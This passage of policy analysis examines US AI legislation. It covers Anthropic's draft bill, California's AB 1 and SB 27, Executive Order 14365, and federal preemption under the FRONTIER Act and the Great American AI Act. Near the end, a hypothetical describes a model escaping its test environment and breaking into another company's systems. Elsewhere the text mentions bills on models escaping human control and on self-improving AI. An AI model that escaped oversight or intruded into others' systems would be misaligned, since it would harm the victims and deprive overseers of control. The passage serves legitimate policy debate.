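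Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October, after the company circulated it privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Going to court first addresses the concern about prior restraint better than the FRONTIER Act does, but it could delay action by days in an emergency, although judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

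### California's AB 1

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the bills by a writer on AI who supports them, AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The change would bring developer C under the law. Because the EU also uses 10^25, companies could count their compute once for both sets of rules.

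The bill would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. It counts recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so the law could cover an automated laboratory without proof that a particular incident was foreseeable.

Under a California bill, the state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large AI developers. This would address a weakness in the voluntary arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn, because a company could not respond to a harsh report by picking a friendlier assessor. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

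The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release. This is a lot of power for an office that now mainly receives reports, and it would need far more technical staff than its current work requires. AB 1 includes a section on a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might supply that staff. Courts would also need to be able to review the orders quickly, for the same reasons as in Washington.

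Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra both back new rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1, and several OpenAI employees have praised it, according to Mowshowitz. That is a better start than SB 1047 had, though these employees do not speak for OpenAI.

### SB 27 and the pace of AI research

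State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how fast laboratories automate their own work. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for safety, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

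This is a sensible way to write the duty, because auditors can count chips and hours, while nobody has an agreed measure of how close a laboratory is to losing control of its research. But the office would face the same measurement problem when choosing the limit. Becker wants a way to slow development when capabilities outpace safety, and the office would need some evidence that this had happened.

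A percentage limit could also fail to slow anything. If the office capped research at 40% of a company's computing power, a company with one million chips could use 400,000 for research. If it bought another million to serve customers, it could use 800,000 and still comply. A small laboratory without customers would have to leave 60% of its chips idle, rent them out or use them for safety work. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who liked AB 1, had doubts about caps of this kind. Mowshowitz also writes that the bill might include absolute limits on capability, which would avoid this problem but require good tests.

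Foreign competition is a more serious objection to SB 27 than to a reporting law. If SB 27 halved the speed of the leading American laboratories, a foreign laboratory six months behind would catch up in a year. Companies might also move research to another state, depending on how far California's jurisdiction extends. Supporters reply that competition is why companies won't slow down on their own. According to White, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said that companies were largely skipping basic safety practices because none would risk falling behind.

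The bill could also take effect too late. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told his followers that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stressed the uncertainty. An ordinary California law passed in September 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. The Legislature can make an urgent law take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

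According to Mowshowitz, SB 11 would go further and impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the Senate package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. Other bills introduced that day would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control.

None of the California measures described here addresses the risk that a society slowly hands its decisions to AI. Rules requiring governments to keep trained officials would help, but they would not bind developers.

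### Executive Order 14365

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, so Congress could displace all the state laws and any bills that pass. Congress can specify which state laws a federal law displaces, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one even if Congress did not mention it. An executive order cannot override state law by itself.

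President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, therefore targets state AI laws indirectly. It told the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over these laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the ones the department considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also asked White House staff to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws.

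The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the order has not stopped states from legislating. New York completed its RAISE Act in March and Illinois passed its law in July. California still has SB 53, and White reports that Bonta's office is monitoring developers' compliance with it.

The administration's legal case against such laws also looks weak. One of the order's arguments is that states may not regulate commerce across the whole country. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. By the same reasoning, a state can probably require a safety report on an AI model.

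### A three-year bar on state laws

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order can't do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act revived the proposal, shortened the ban to three years, and combined it with federal duties.

The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not general laws, claims for damages, or rules on how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois could all be overridden. Trahan's office confirmed in a document that these laws would be "federalized", though Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish that from preemption. The draft would also override California's law on disclosing training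 data.

If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 March 2027, states could not have regulated model development until 1 March 2030. New York's law would have been in force for two months before the ban, and Illinois's audits would not have begun, so legislators would have learned almost nothing from either.

Supporters want one rule in place of what Peters called "a fifty-state patchwork". The burden of complying with the three frontier laws is easy to exaggerate, because they are so similar. A developer that reports incidents posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, and all others within 72, would meet the deadlines in all three states. The argument for a single rule will get stronger if California enacts SB 27 and other states choose different limits on research, since a single laboratory can't easily work under two sets of limits at once.

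Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum in state law into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft arguably meets that test on audits, but it fails for AB 1 and SB 27, whose central provisions regulate development and have no equivalent in the draft.

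The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, but it covers fewer subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports. It would preempt the main duties in SB 53, the provisions on evaluators in AB 1 and the monthly reports in SB 27. It does not list limits on computing power or state shutdown orders, so the bill's text would displace California's mildest rules while leaving room for some of its harshest. A court might still find that such limits and orders conflict with the federal scheme.

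### If no federal duty replaced the state laws

If Congress overrode the state frontier laws without replacing them, Developer A, with its $20 billion in revenue, could remove its safety framework from its website the next day. It could train a new model and use it internally without sending any state a summary of the risks. It could also skip its test for biological weapons without violating any American frontier law.

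General law would still apply in some cases. Regulators could sue if the company falsely told customers it had run the test, but probably not if it openly announced that it no longer ran such tests. An employee who reported the skipped test would have less protection, because skipping it would no longer break a frontier law.

If the model then escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems, developer A would have no duty to report a critical safety incident to a state. Some other laws could apply, but only after the harm. Data breach laws might require developer A to notify people whose personal information had leaked. If somebody traced the attack, the victim could sue for its losses and prosecutors could consider hacking charges. Survivors of a catastrophe could bring negligence claims.

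Developer A sells in Europe, so it would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks there and answer the AI Office's questions. American officials would have no right to see those answers. A developer that stayed out of the EU would have no such duties, and US federal testing would remain voluntary for both.

The FRONTIER Act could produce this situation for a while, although neither it nor the June draft is meant to. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, while the incident system might not exist until 28 August 2027 and the federal framework rule might not apply until 1 March 2028. A court could avoid the gap by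 deciding that the ban on "new substantive obligations" does not affect laws already in force. Congress could avoid it more reliably by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
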